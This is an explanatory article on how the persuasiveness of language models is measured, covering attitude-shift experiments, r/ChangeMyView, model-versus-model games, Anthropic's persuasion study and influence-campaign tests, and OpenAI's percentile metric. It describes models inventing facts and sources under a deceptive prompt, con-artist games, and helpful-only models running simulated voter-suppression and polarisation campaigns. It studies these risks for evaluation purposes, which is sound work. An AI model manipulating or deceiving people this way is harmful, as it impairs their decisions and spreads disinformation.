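# Persuasion Scores of Language Models as a Sign of Good Writing and as a Warning of Manipulation

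## How the persuasiveness of a language model is measured

A persuasion evaluation tests how much text from a language model changes what people believe or do. A language model is a computer program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned to write from a very large body of text. The companies that make these models run persuasion evaluations as part of safety testing, and university researchers run them to study topics such as political messaging.

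A language model's persuasiveness is usually reported as a single score. A high score can be evidence that the model writes clearly and argues well, but also that it could talk people into things that are bad for them. The AI company Anthropic gave both reasons for comparing its Claude models with human writers in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), where it described persuasiveness as a proxy for how well models match human skill and said that persuasion may be tied to misuse such as disinformation. Whether one score can support both interpretations depends on what it measures.

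### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion in this broad sense into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases (predictable errors of judgement that come from mental shortcuts) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair a person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. Playing on someone's emotions can also be manipulative, even if it plants no false belief.

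Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. One influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses, is that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits misdirection and gaslighting well but fits nagging and guilt trips badly, since most people would call those manipulative even though the target can hardly fail to notice them. Even with a definition, manipulation is hard to separate from fair persuasion in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Fair persuasion can also have bad results. For example, someone can give a parent excellent reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to it.

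A persuasion score records how far readers changed their minds, but whether they were manipulated depends on how they were persuaded. Suppose two leaflets argue for a new bus lane, one citing a real traffic study and the other an invented study with the same figures. Readers who cannot check the source will probably move about as far either way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and not manipulative efficacy, because a change of belief after a conversation may result partly from fair arguments. To learn about the manipulation itself, the researchers had to count the model's manipulative cues separately.

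### Attitude shift

In the simplest design, researchers ask people how much they agree with a claim, have them read a text arguing for it, and then ask again. The difference between the two answers is the attitude shift. Anthropic's study used this design with a scale from 1 to 7. The design's great advantage is that it measures change in actual readers, but their answers also change for reasons unrelated to the text. People get distracted or guess what the researcher hopes to find. They may also be reluctant to move far from their first answer, which would make the measured shift too small.

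A control group helps separate the effect of a text from changes that would have happened without it. In an invented example, readers are randomly split into two groups and rate their agreement with a claim twice on a scale from 0 to 100. The first group reads a text between the two ratings, and its average rises from 50 to 60. The second group doesn't read the text, and its average rises from 50 to 52. A before-and-after study of the first group alone would show a shift of 10 points. But 2 of those points would have appeared without the text, so its effect is 8 percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one point on the 0–100 scale.

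Researchers can leave the first answer out of the calculation because random assignment makes the groups' average opinions roughly equal at the start. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) generally measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end (60 minus 52, in the invented example).

The measured effect depends heavily on what the control group does. In that study, the control group had no persuasive conversation. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, it read information cards that leaned towards one side, so the effect is what the chatbot added beyond those cards. An 8-point effect would be more impressive in the second design than in the first. An average also doesn't show how the change is spread. An average of 8 points could mean that nearly everyone moved a little, or that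 one reader in five moved by 40 points and the rest didn't move.

Neither version of attitude shift alone shows whether the change lasts or whether anyone acts on it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore added tasks in which participants could commit to a cause or put money behind their stated view. A more basic limitation is that experiments of this kind ensure that people receive the message, so they miss cases where it would never reach them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot tried to bring universal basic income into people's ordinary conversations without disclosing the aim. The treatment group had 92,308 sessions, and the researchers altered the platform partway through to create more openings for the subject, but 40% of the group never encountered universal basic income.

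### Ratings and side-by-side choices

Another approach is to ask readers about the text instead of about their own opinions. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) asked people which of two short texts used more persuasive language, and whether marginally, moderately or heavily more. Three people judged each of 2,697 pairs. They agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Pauli et al. then trained a model on the answers to score new texts automatically. They say explicitly that they measured a style of writing, which a text can have even if it fails to persuade.

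Such judgements are easy to collect and can pick up small differences between texts, but they don't measure influence. Suppose the readers in the invented example also rate the text's persuasiveness at 4 out of 5 on average. They could give the same rating whether the text shifted their views by 8 points, had no effect, or moved them away from its position. A reader who agreed completely from the start may admire the text and give it 5, but has no room left to move. Another may find it clumsy and give it 2, yet learn a fact that shifts their view by 20 points.

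Researchers disagree about how well ratings of persuasiveness track actual effects. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. They concluded that the ratings are valuable for planning campaigns. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, cite the same work in support of the view that the relationship is relatively weak. A correlation of 0.41 leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. A correlation across readers also doesn't establish which of two texts works better. Within each text, the readers who rate it highly may be the ones whose attitudes shift most, yet the text with the lower average rating may produce the larger average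 shift. Ranking models by their ratings therefore requires evidence from comparing texts, not just individual readers.

A model can also be rated highly without arguing soundly. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compared 13 people and 9 model variants in 192 debates on UK politics. The model variants took the top nine places in a ranking based on 9,702 side-by-side judgements by readers. They dropped substantially when the researchers instead decided the winners by formal rules of debate that tracked what each side had committed itself to.

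### r/ChangeMyView and the delta

Much of this research draws on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) describe how it works in *Winning Arguments*. Posters must explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters and be open to changing their minds. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains why and how. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. Most posts end without a delta.

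Researchers value the delta because a real person gives it, about an opinion they actually hold, with no experimenter prompting them. But it doesn't show how far the person's view moved. *Change My View?* (2026) separates full reversals from partial revisions and from concessions, where the poster grants a good point but keeps the original view. The delta doesn't distinguish between these, and smaller shifts may not earn one at all. The forum's users have also chosen to be there and are presumably easier to persuade than most people. Finally, the number of deltas a challenger wins depends on timing as well as the quality of the replies. In discussions with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth.

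Other kinds of test also use material from the forum. OpenAI's ChangeMyView percentile, for example, compares readers' ratings of model and human replies, so a high percentile does not mean that a model won many deltas.

### Games between two models

Persuasiveness can also be measured without human participants, by having one model try to persuade another and scoring it on how the target responds. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) had models argue with each other over several turns to measure how well each one persuades and how easily it is persuaded. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted two games that OpenAI had used. In MakeMePay, the persuader plays a con artist seeking a donation from a target who has $100. In MakeMeSay, the persuader tries to get the target to say a secret codeword without the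 target noticing.

Games between models are easy to repeat, every model can face the same opponent, and researchers can stage frauds that it would be unethical to try on people. But a model may not respond as a person would. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with 3,016 pairs of real replies from r/ChangeMyView, only one of which in each pair had won a delta. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed "their" view. Their agreement with the real posters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. People responded to new material and assertive wording, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Some of the mismatch may come from the delta, which is a noisy signal, but noise is unlikely to explain all of it because the models agreed with one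 another considerably more than with people.

A model's persuasiveness ranking also depends on the test. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated tests on the same fifteen models, and in seven of the tests the target of persuasion was a model. Seven models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean an identical order.

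A persuasion score reflects both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to do so. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and among the bottom two on all three stable tests of manipulation. It refused every game of MakeMeSay, and each refusal counted as zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when told to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it did argue as told, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. So a model with a low manipulation score may be very good at manipulation but decline to do it.

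### The two readings

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has abilities that could contribute to severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists persuasion and manipulation among these abilities, alongside cyber-attacks and the acquisition of weapons. Developers hope for a high score on an ordinary benchmark, such as one in mathematics, but a high score here is a reason for concern and may justify delaying training or withholding a release. The evaluation covers the harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it used the ability harmfully itself, while separate tests examine whether it is inclined to do so. A capable model that refuses the test's requests can therefore look harmless, even though a user who got around the refusals would have access to its full ability. Developers can get a better estimate by testing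 a model before its final safety training. OpenAI later removed persuasion from the risks that its safety framework tracks.

There is still a good case for treating persuasiveness as a skill. A doctor has to convince patients to finish a course of treatment, an advocate has to convince a court, and a teacher has to get a class to care about a subject. People also seek out persuasion, and El-Sayed and colleagues give weight-management services and educational coaching as examples. Jones and Bergen describe an experiment in which ChatGPT rewrote real consumer complaints, and participants' ratings of the chance of compensation rose from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 7. Such help benefits people who have a fair grievance but write poorly. Training the ability out of a model would probably make it a worse writing assistant.

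Those who see a danger can accept all of this and still argue that the skill has different consequences once it is cheap and available in quantity. A fraudster or propagandist who relies on human writers has to find and pay them, and each writer can hold only a limited number of conversations. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, expects that systems with superhuman powers of persuasion will probably become a commodity. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a model can adjust its approach after every answer in a long exchange that no human reviews. ChatGPT could improve a complaint letter in the same way for a customer who had made up the grievance, and a rise from 2.8 to 3.5 would not show whether the grievance was real.

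## Anthropic's 2024 comparison of Claude models with human writers

Anthropic published its persuasion study on 9 April 2024, when Claude 3 Opus was its most capable model. Esin Durmus and five colleagues studied whether larger and newer models are more persuasive, and how models compare with people. The five models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design still matters because each model's score is an average over honest and deceptive writing, which limits what readers can conclude from it.

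### How the study worked

The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected people to have few settled opinions, such as online content moderation, ethical guidelines for space exploration and the proper use of AI-generated content. Each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, for a total of 56. The researchers mostly avoided heavily debated subjects because people's views on them tend to be entrenched. This choice makes differences between writers easier to detect, but the same writers would probably have shifted readers less on a subject like gun control.

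For each claim, three participants each wrote an argument of about 250 words, using any approach they liked. They knew that other participants would evaluate their texts and that the most persuasive author would receive a bonus. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims. Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku were compact models, which are smaller, faster and cheaper. Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus were frontier models, which are larger and more capable.

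The study's 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support) before and after reading one argument for it. Three people read each argument, and its score was their average change in rating. If one reader moved from 4 to 5 and the other two didn't move, the argument scored a third of a point. If a second reader had also moved up a point, the score would have doubled. Scores for single arguments are very noisy for this reason, so the study's conclusions depend on averages over many arguments.

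As a control, the researchers had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as that water freezes at 0°C at standard atmospheric pressure. Readers' answers hardly changed, so careless or random answers probably don't explain the main results. Still, this is a weaker check than having a separate group rate the same policy claims twice without reading an argument. A participant who wants to please the researchers can easily report a new opinion about space exploration, but would look foolish agreeing that water freezes at some other temperature.

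Anthropic acknowledged that some people may have reported larger shifts to seem persuadable or to follow the instructions properly. That would inflate the scores, but there is no obvious reason it would inflate one model's scores more than another's. The study is therefore better evidence of which models were more persuasive than of how much any of them changed people's views.

### Results

Newer models scored higher within each class. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than Claude Instant 1.2, and the frontier models' scores rose from Claude 1.3 to Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus. Human writers scored highest, but the difference between them and Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. Most readers either kept their first rating or raised it by one point, whoever had written the argument.

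Anthropic described the pattern as a general scaling trend, in which models become more persuasive as they get larger and more capable. Five models are too few to establish what caused the improvement, because successive generations can differ in training data and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves and writes) as well as in size. The data do support the conclusion that Anthropic's models had become more persuasive on this test.

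Two arguments for regulating emotional AI companions were equally persuasive but differed in content. Claude 3 Opus wrote about effects on society, such as unhealthy dependence and social withdrawal, while a human writer concentrated on individual psychology, including the artificial stimulation of hormones involved in attachment. Despite their equal scores, one text might be better written than the other, and only one might be accurate.

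### The deceptive prompt

Anthropic had each Claude model write arguments using four prompts. For the "compelling case" prompt, the model had to write an argument that would convince someone undecided, sceptical or even opposed. For the "role-playing expert" prompt, it had to act as an expert persuasive writer and combine appeals to emotion, logic and the speaker's credibility. A third prompt called for convincing logical reasoning. The "deceptive" prompt allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

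The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. Reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, even when the evidence was inaccurate. Anthropic suggested that people may not always check what they read, and that persuasive ability may be linked to the spread of disinformation. Later experiments on political persuasion found a similar tension between persuasiveness and accuracy.

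Readers responded more to reasons than to rhetoric, but the appearance of evidence was enough to move them. The result therefore supports the view of persuasiveness as writing skill less than it might seem to. A good writer does support a case with evidence instead of leaning on emotive language. But an invented statistic can be more precise and better suited to the argument than any real one, so a model that is free to invent has an advantage unrelated to writing well.

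The headline score averages the results from all four prompts, so it includes this advantage. Suppose model A shifts readers by 0.4 points with each of the three other prompts and by 0.8 with the deceptive one, while model B shifts them by 0.5 with every prompt. Both models would have a headline score of 0.5, but model B would be the better choice for anyone who wanted help with an honest essay.

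The comparison with people has the same flaw. The instructions didn't forbid human writers to make up statistics, but they didn't invite it either, whereas a quarter of each model's prompts did. Claude 3 Opus might have fallen further behind the human writers without the deceptive prompt. Leaving out the expert role-play might have helped it, though, since emotional and rhetorical language did comparatively badly.

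The average isn't a good measure of danger either. Someone planning a disinformation campaign would try several prompts and keep the one that worked best, so the relevant figure would be the model's highest score. Anthropic charted the results for each prompt separately, and those figures are more informative about both writing skill and danger. A measure of honest writing skill would have to exclude the deceptive prompt and check the remaining texts for accuracy, because a model can get facts wrong without being told to.

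### Was Claude 3 Opus as persuasive as people?

Anthropic described Claude 3 Opus as "roughly as persuasive as humans" based on a test that found no statistically significant difference between the two. This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds, because the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.

By a rough calculation, the study would more often than not have missed a true gap of 0.1 points between Claude 3 Opus and the human writers. Three writers for each of 56 claims makes 168 human arguments and, with three readers each, 504 pairs of ratings. If Claude 3 Opus wrote one argument per claim and prompt, it produced 224 arguments, which received 672 pairs of ratings. If individual shifts also had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 0.06 points. A gap of 0.1 points could be a sizeable fraction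 of the whole effect, since most readers moved by one point or not at all. The real uncertainty was probably greater, because readers of the same argument are not fully independent of one another.

The t-tests that Anthropic reported were designed to detect differences, so they can't show that two writers are equally persuasive. To show that, researchers need to decide beforehand the largest gap they would consider unimportant, and then show that the true gap is very probably smaller. Readers' reluctance to move far from their first rating may also have compressed all the scores, making differences harder to find.

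The result also depends on who the human writers were. They had a financial incentive, and some may have written well, but they were not experts in persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that experts might have been more persuasive than both the models and these writers. It correctly noted that this would not affect the comparison between its own models.

Earlier research gives another reason not to treat "human level" as a fixed standard. As Anthropic explained, Bai and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, could match human arguments on six controversial issues, including smoking bans and assault weapons. Goldstein and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3 could produce propaganda about as persuasive as existing human propaganda. Yet Claude 2 scored below the human writers in Anthropic's study. The studies' results may differ because of the choice of writers and topics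 as much as because of the models.

Each reader in the study saw a single text and couldn't question it, and Anthropic thought a conversation might be more persuasive. The researchers didn't test arguments that a person had edited after a model wrote them, which is probably how many people would use a model. The texts were all in English, and Anthropic thought the topics were probably relevant mainly within the United States.

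### The two readings and the press

Anthropic itself treated the score as both a sign of good writing and a warning of manipulation. To explain why persuasion matters, it began with ordinary examples: companies selling products, healthcare providers encouraging healthier habits and politicians seeking votes. It also said that the risk of misuse is hard to study because the most realistic test would be something like an actual disinformation campaign, which would be dangerous and unethical to run.

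Different parts of the study support reading persuasion scores as a sign of writing skill and as a warning of misuse. Claude 3 Opus came close to the persuasiveness of people who were trying to win a bonus, which suggests skill. The success of the deceptive prompt is the most direct evidence of the potential for misuse. The headline score mixes the two, so it can't be used to measure either one separately.

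Press coverage also included both readings but gave them different weight. Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* claimed more in its headline than the statistics support. It said the study mattered mainly because of the danger of disinformation and of people acting against their own interests, and mentioned it alongside Elon Musk's prediction that AI would outsmart the smartest human by the end of 2025. Further down, it noted that the study had avoided the most contentious debates in an election year, and quoted the researchers' warning that the results might not transfer to the real world.

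Tom's Guide's *Claude 3 AI is almost as good as a human at persuading* was closer to the data on this point, reporting that the human texts had scored highest. It first treated persuasion as a valuable skill that people study through books and college classes, but then predicted that the next generation of models would be better than humans, and ended by calling for guardrails. Both articles mentioned the deceptive prompt and raised misuse as a concern, but neither reported that this prompt had been the most persuasive.

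### Models as judges

Recruiting thousands of readers is slow and expensive, so the researchers also tried to automate the procedure. They had models generate claims and arguments and then stand in for the readers. The resulting scores did not correlate well with those from people. Anthropic suggested that the models might favour their own arguments, might be sycophantic and agree with whatever they had just read, or might not yet understand social context well enough to judge persuasiveness.

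Noise in the human scores may also help explain the weak correlation. Suppose that differences between texts account for a tenth of the variation in individual readers' shifts, and the rest comes from the readers and from chance. An average of three readers would then have a reliability of only 0.25. Even perfect ratings of the texts' persuasiveness would correlate with those averages at just 0.5, the square root of 0.25. So the weak correlation doesn't prove that the models judged badly. But Chen and colleagues later found that models agreed with one another considerably more than with people about which Reddit replies had changed someone's view, which suggests that model judges make systematic errors.

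*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) was more favourable to language models. It tested them on a dataset of debates, audience votes and information about the voters. The models did about as well as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones and at working out which arguments would appeal to a particular person. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because a model may recognise the stronger side in a debate and still be poor at estimating whether a text will move a reader from 4 to 5 on a scale.

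Anthropic released its claims, arguments and scores, and other researchers have since used them to test automatic methods of estimating persuasiveness. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* found that models made better predictions across a group of datasets that included Anthropic's when they considered six strategies, including attacks on reputation, distraction and manipulative wording. This doesn't establish that manipulative wording persuades people, because considering it could also improve predictions if it were more common in unpersuasive texts.

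### Persuasion in Anthropic's safety policies

At the time of the study, Anthropic dealt with harmful persuasion mainly through rules for users, which applied regardless of how persuasive a model was. The rules prohibited fraud, political campaigning, lobbying, coordinated inauthentic behaviour (networks of accounts that hide who runs them) and passing off Claude's output as human writing. Anthropic used automated and manual checks to find violations.

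A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of ability at which the developer has to strengthen a model's safeguards. Anthropic sets such thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for the most severe risks. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly causes. Persuasion does not fit that definition neatly, because any harm usually depends on what the persuaded people then do.

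Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set thresholds for helping people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for automating AI research. It put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities that needed further investigation. Persuasion was on neither list. In a footnote linking to the 2024 study, Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but described the capability as "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". The study partly supports this judgment, because it ranked five models without identifying a level of persuasiveness at which serious harm becomes likely, and a threshold needs such a level.

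Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no persuasion threshold either. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. For misaligned systems, the policy recommends that developers' safety arguments include evidence that their models are not inclined to deceive or manipulate users. This recommendation addresses manipulation that a model might attempt on its own initiative, but not a propagandist's use of the model.

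Anthropic has since adopted thresholds for manipulation in a different document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. It announced the framework in December 2025 to comply with a new California law on AI transparency. The announcement's list of risks did not include harmful manipulation, but the list on Anthropic's Transparency Hub did by July 2026. Regulation probably contributed to the change, because the framework also covers Anthropic's obligations under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which includes harmful manipulation as a risk category.

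The thresholds in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concern influence campaigns. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their awareness. A model could write essays as persuasive as any human's and still be far from either tier. Such campaigns are a practical concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious uses of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

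### Testing for influence campaigns

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a test of this ability. A model gets tools for operating on simulated social media platforms, which try to moderate and counter its activity. In one scenario, it has to run a fake grassroots campaign to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a political candidate. In the other, it has to inflame social divisions with emotionally charged messages for different groups. To measure ability separately from willingness, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, with less of the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests.

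The helpful-only Claude Mythos Preview met an average of 59.5% of the success criteria in the voter scenario and 42.1% in the polarisation scenario, compared with 54.4% and 33.7% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that the new model still needed substantial human direction for most steps, and outside evaluators reached similar results. The fully trained model completed almost none of the tasks because it generally refused to start.

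Anthropic revised the test for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and changed the scoring system, so the new scores can't be compared directly with the earlier percentages. By September, the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Claude Opus 5. The new results were within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classified them as inconclusive. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets of the campaign, so the test couldn't show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their new beliefs.

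The failed attempt to automate the 2024 study is a good reason to take the second problem seriously. If models are poor substitutes for readers of a 250-word argument, they may be even worse substitutes for people targeted by a campaign for weeks. The test is therefore only weak evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 can manipulate people, but it isn't evidence that the model can't, and a score near the maximum is not reassuring.

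The fully trained version again refused the tasks, which helps explain why Dementaviciute and colleagues recorded low manipulation scores for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, but with stricter safeguards.

Anthropic also tests how its models respond to more ordinary requests about politics. In a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate prompts about elections, Claude Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the harmful prompts and refused none of the legitimate ones. When asked for a scene in a novel about a deceptive phone call about polling locations, the model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked just as well in a real call.

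Another test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political perspectives, some of which ask the model to convince the user of a position. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Claude Mythos 5, partly because it treated the persuasion requests more equally. It also refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1%. Anthropic counts the lower refusal rate as an improvement, although it wants the released model to refuse in the influence-campaign scenarios.

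## OpenAI's ChangeMyView percentile

Anthropic never set a threshold for persuasiveness itself, but under the safety framework that OpenAI adopted in December 2023, a model could be too persuasive to release. One of OpenAI's tests for this used posts from the forum r/ChangeMyView. OpenAI's own evaluators graded people's replies to the posts alongside replies by models, and they gave the model replies higher marks than most of the human ones. The evaluators were not the people whose views the replies were meant to change, so the result is better evidence of skill in writing arguments than of the ability to change people's beliefs.

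### The four persuasion levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) explained how the company would track catastrophic risks, which it defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. It covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, with four levels for each. The persuasion levels compared a model's output with that of increasingly effective human persuaders.

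| Level | Persuasive effect comparable to | OpenAI's reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Similar to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
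| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: the model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

These levels depend on the effort persuasion takes as well as its quality. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes so much human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level with almost no human effort. An endless supply of average opinion pieces was therefore enough for a Medium rating, even if the model wrote no better than people.

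OpenAI planned to rate each model before and after mitigations, which are safeguards such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. It could release a model only if the rating after mitigation was Medium or lower. It could keep developing a model rated High after mitigation, but if the rating was still Critical, it would need better safeguards before making the model more capable. An internal Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence and make recommendations. The company's leadership would then decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

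The framework gave the example of a newly trained model that reached High for persuasion. OpenAI would hold the model back until safeguards reduced the risk to Medium, and would tighten security so that groups such as foreign disinformation operations couldn't steal the version without safeguards.

Researchers can test whether a model has reached Medium by comparing its articles with published opinion pieces. High is much harder to test. OpenAI didn't define a country-wide change agent, but the phrase suggests someone like a party leader or a famous campaigner. Such people persuade through reputation, organisation and an audience built over years, and an experiment with a few paragraphs of text can't reproduce them. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad the framework existed, but found it very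 vague in several places and thought the Critical thresholds seemed too high.

OpenAI also listed hypothetical test results to illustrate how it might justify a rating. Researchers would test whether a model's articles, or long conversations with a digital "friend", changed people's political beliefs. They would also test whether people donated to a charity, installed a browser extension or typed their passwords into a phishing site. All of these tests measure the effect on the person the model is trying to influence, whereas the ChangeMyView test measures what other people think of the attempt.

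### How the test worked

OpenAI (2024) described the test in the system card for o1, the safety report released with the model. OpenAI (2025) repeated the description almost word for word in the card for o3-mini. OpenAI collected existing posts from the forum, along with human replies as a baseline, and prompted models to write replies that would persuade the original poster. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or a model reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, using a rubric OpenAI wrote.

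In OpenAI's example post, someone argues that guests should take off their shoes by default, because shoes carry dirt and germs and the owner of the home may find it uncomfortable to ask. A model would have to argue against this rule, and an evaluator would judge how persuasive the argument was.

OpenAI collected 3,000 evaluations and summarised them as a persuasiveness percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. A score of 50 would mean the model and the human writers were evenly matched.

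In May 2024, OpenAI and Reddit announced an agreement that gives OpenAI access to Reddit posts through the site's data interface. OpenAI told TechCrunch in 2025 that the ChangeMyView test was unrelated to this agreement and that it had no plans to release the test. Other researchers therefore can't check the choice of posts, the rubric or the marks. The forum is also public and popular, so a model may have seen some of the test's discussions during training, including replies that won a delta. OpenAI didn't report checking for this in its description of the test. A model that had learned a winning reply could score well without working out the argument itself.

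### The scores

The models in these tests are now several generations old. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2022, ranked in the 38th percentile. o1-mini reached the 77th in September 2024, and the full version of o1 reached the high 80s. In the January 2025 o3-mini card, OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles. The company saw no clear superhuman performance, which it associated with scores well above the 95th percentile.

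Most of the improvement had happened by GPT-4o. The later models, o1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning had brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but it made no obvious difference on this test. Perhaps a short reply to a Reddit post doesn't benefit much from long deliberation. The test may also have been too easy to separate good models from better ones.

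Small differences within the range mean little. If OpenAI divided the 3,000 evaluations equally among the human replies and five models, each group would have 500 ratings, and chance could easily move a score in the mid-80s by two points in either direction. OpenAI didn't say how it divided the evaluations, so the true margin could be smaller or larger.

### The mathematics of the percentile

Statisticians call this kind of percentile a probability of superiority. If M is the rating of a random model reply and H is the rating of a random human reply, the percentile, written as a fraction, is p = P(M > H). It is also the average percentile rank of the model's replies among the human ones, so "percentile" is a reasonable name.

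With two assumptions, p can be converted into a distance between the average ratings. Suppose both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have the same standard deviation, σ. The difference M − H then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, because the variances of two independent quantities add up. If d is the gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations, then p = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Solving for d gives

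d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(p).

For a percentile of 82, Φ⁻¹(0.82) is about 0.915, so the gap is about 1.29 standard deviations. For a percentile of 95, the gap is about 2.33 standard deviations. Φ(d) is the share of human replies that the model's median reply would beat.

| Score | Percentile | Gap in standard deviations | Human replies that the model's median reply would beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38 | −0.43 | 33% |
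| o1-mini | 77 | 1.04 | 85% |
| Figure in the Ars Technica headline | 82 | 1.29 | 90% |
| Top of OpenAI's range for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini | 90 | 1.81 | 97% |
| Start of OpenAI's "superhuman" range | 95 | 2.33 | 99% |

The last column is higher than the percentile for every model that outscored people. At a percentile of 82, a model's typical reply would beat about 90% of the human ones. The percentile is lower because it is an average rank, and a model's occasional weak replies fall a long way down the ranking while its best replies have little room to rise. The headline's comparison with "Reddit users" is also imprecise, because the test compared replies and one person can write many.

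These figures measure how far apart two sets of ratings are, relative to how much the ratings vary, not how many minds changed. Even if the ratings tracked real influence perfectly, the same percentile could describe a trivial advantage or a very large one. Suppose human replies shift their readers by 2 percentage points on average. If the standard deviation between replies is 0.5 points, a model at the 82nd percentile would shift readers by about 2.6 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, it would shift them by about 8.5 points, an advantage that would be worth a great deal to a campaign.

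### Ties, ceilings and noise

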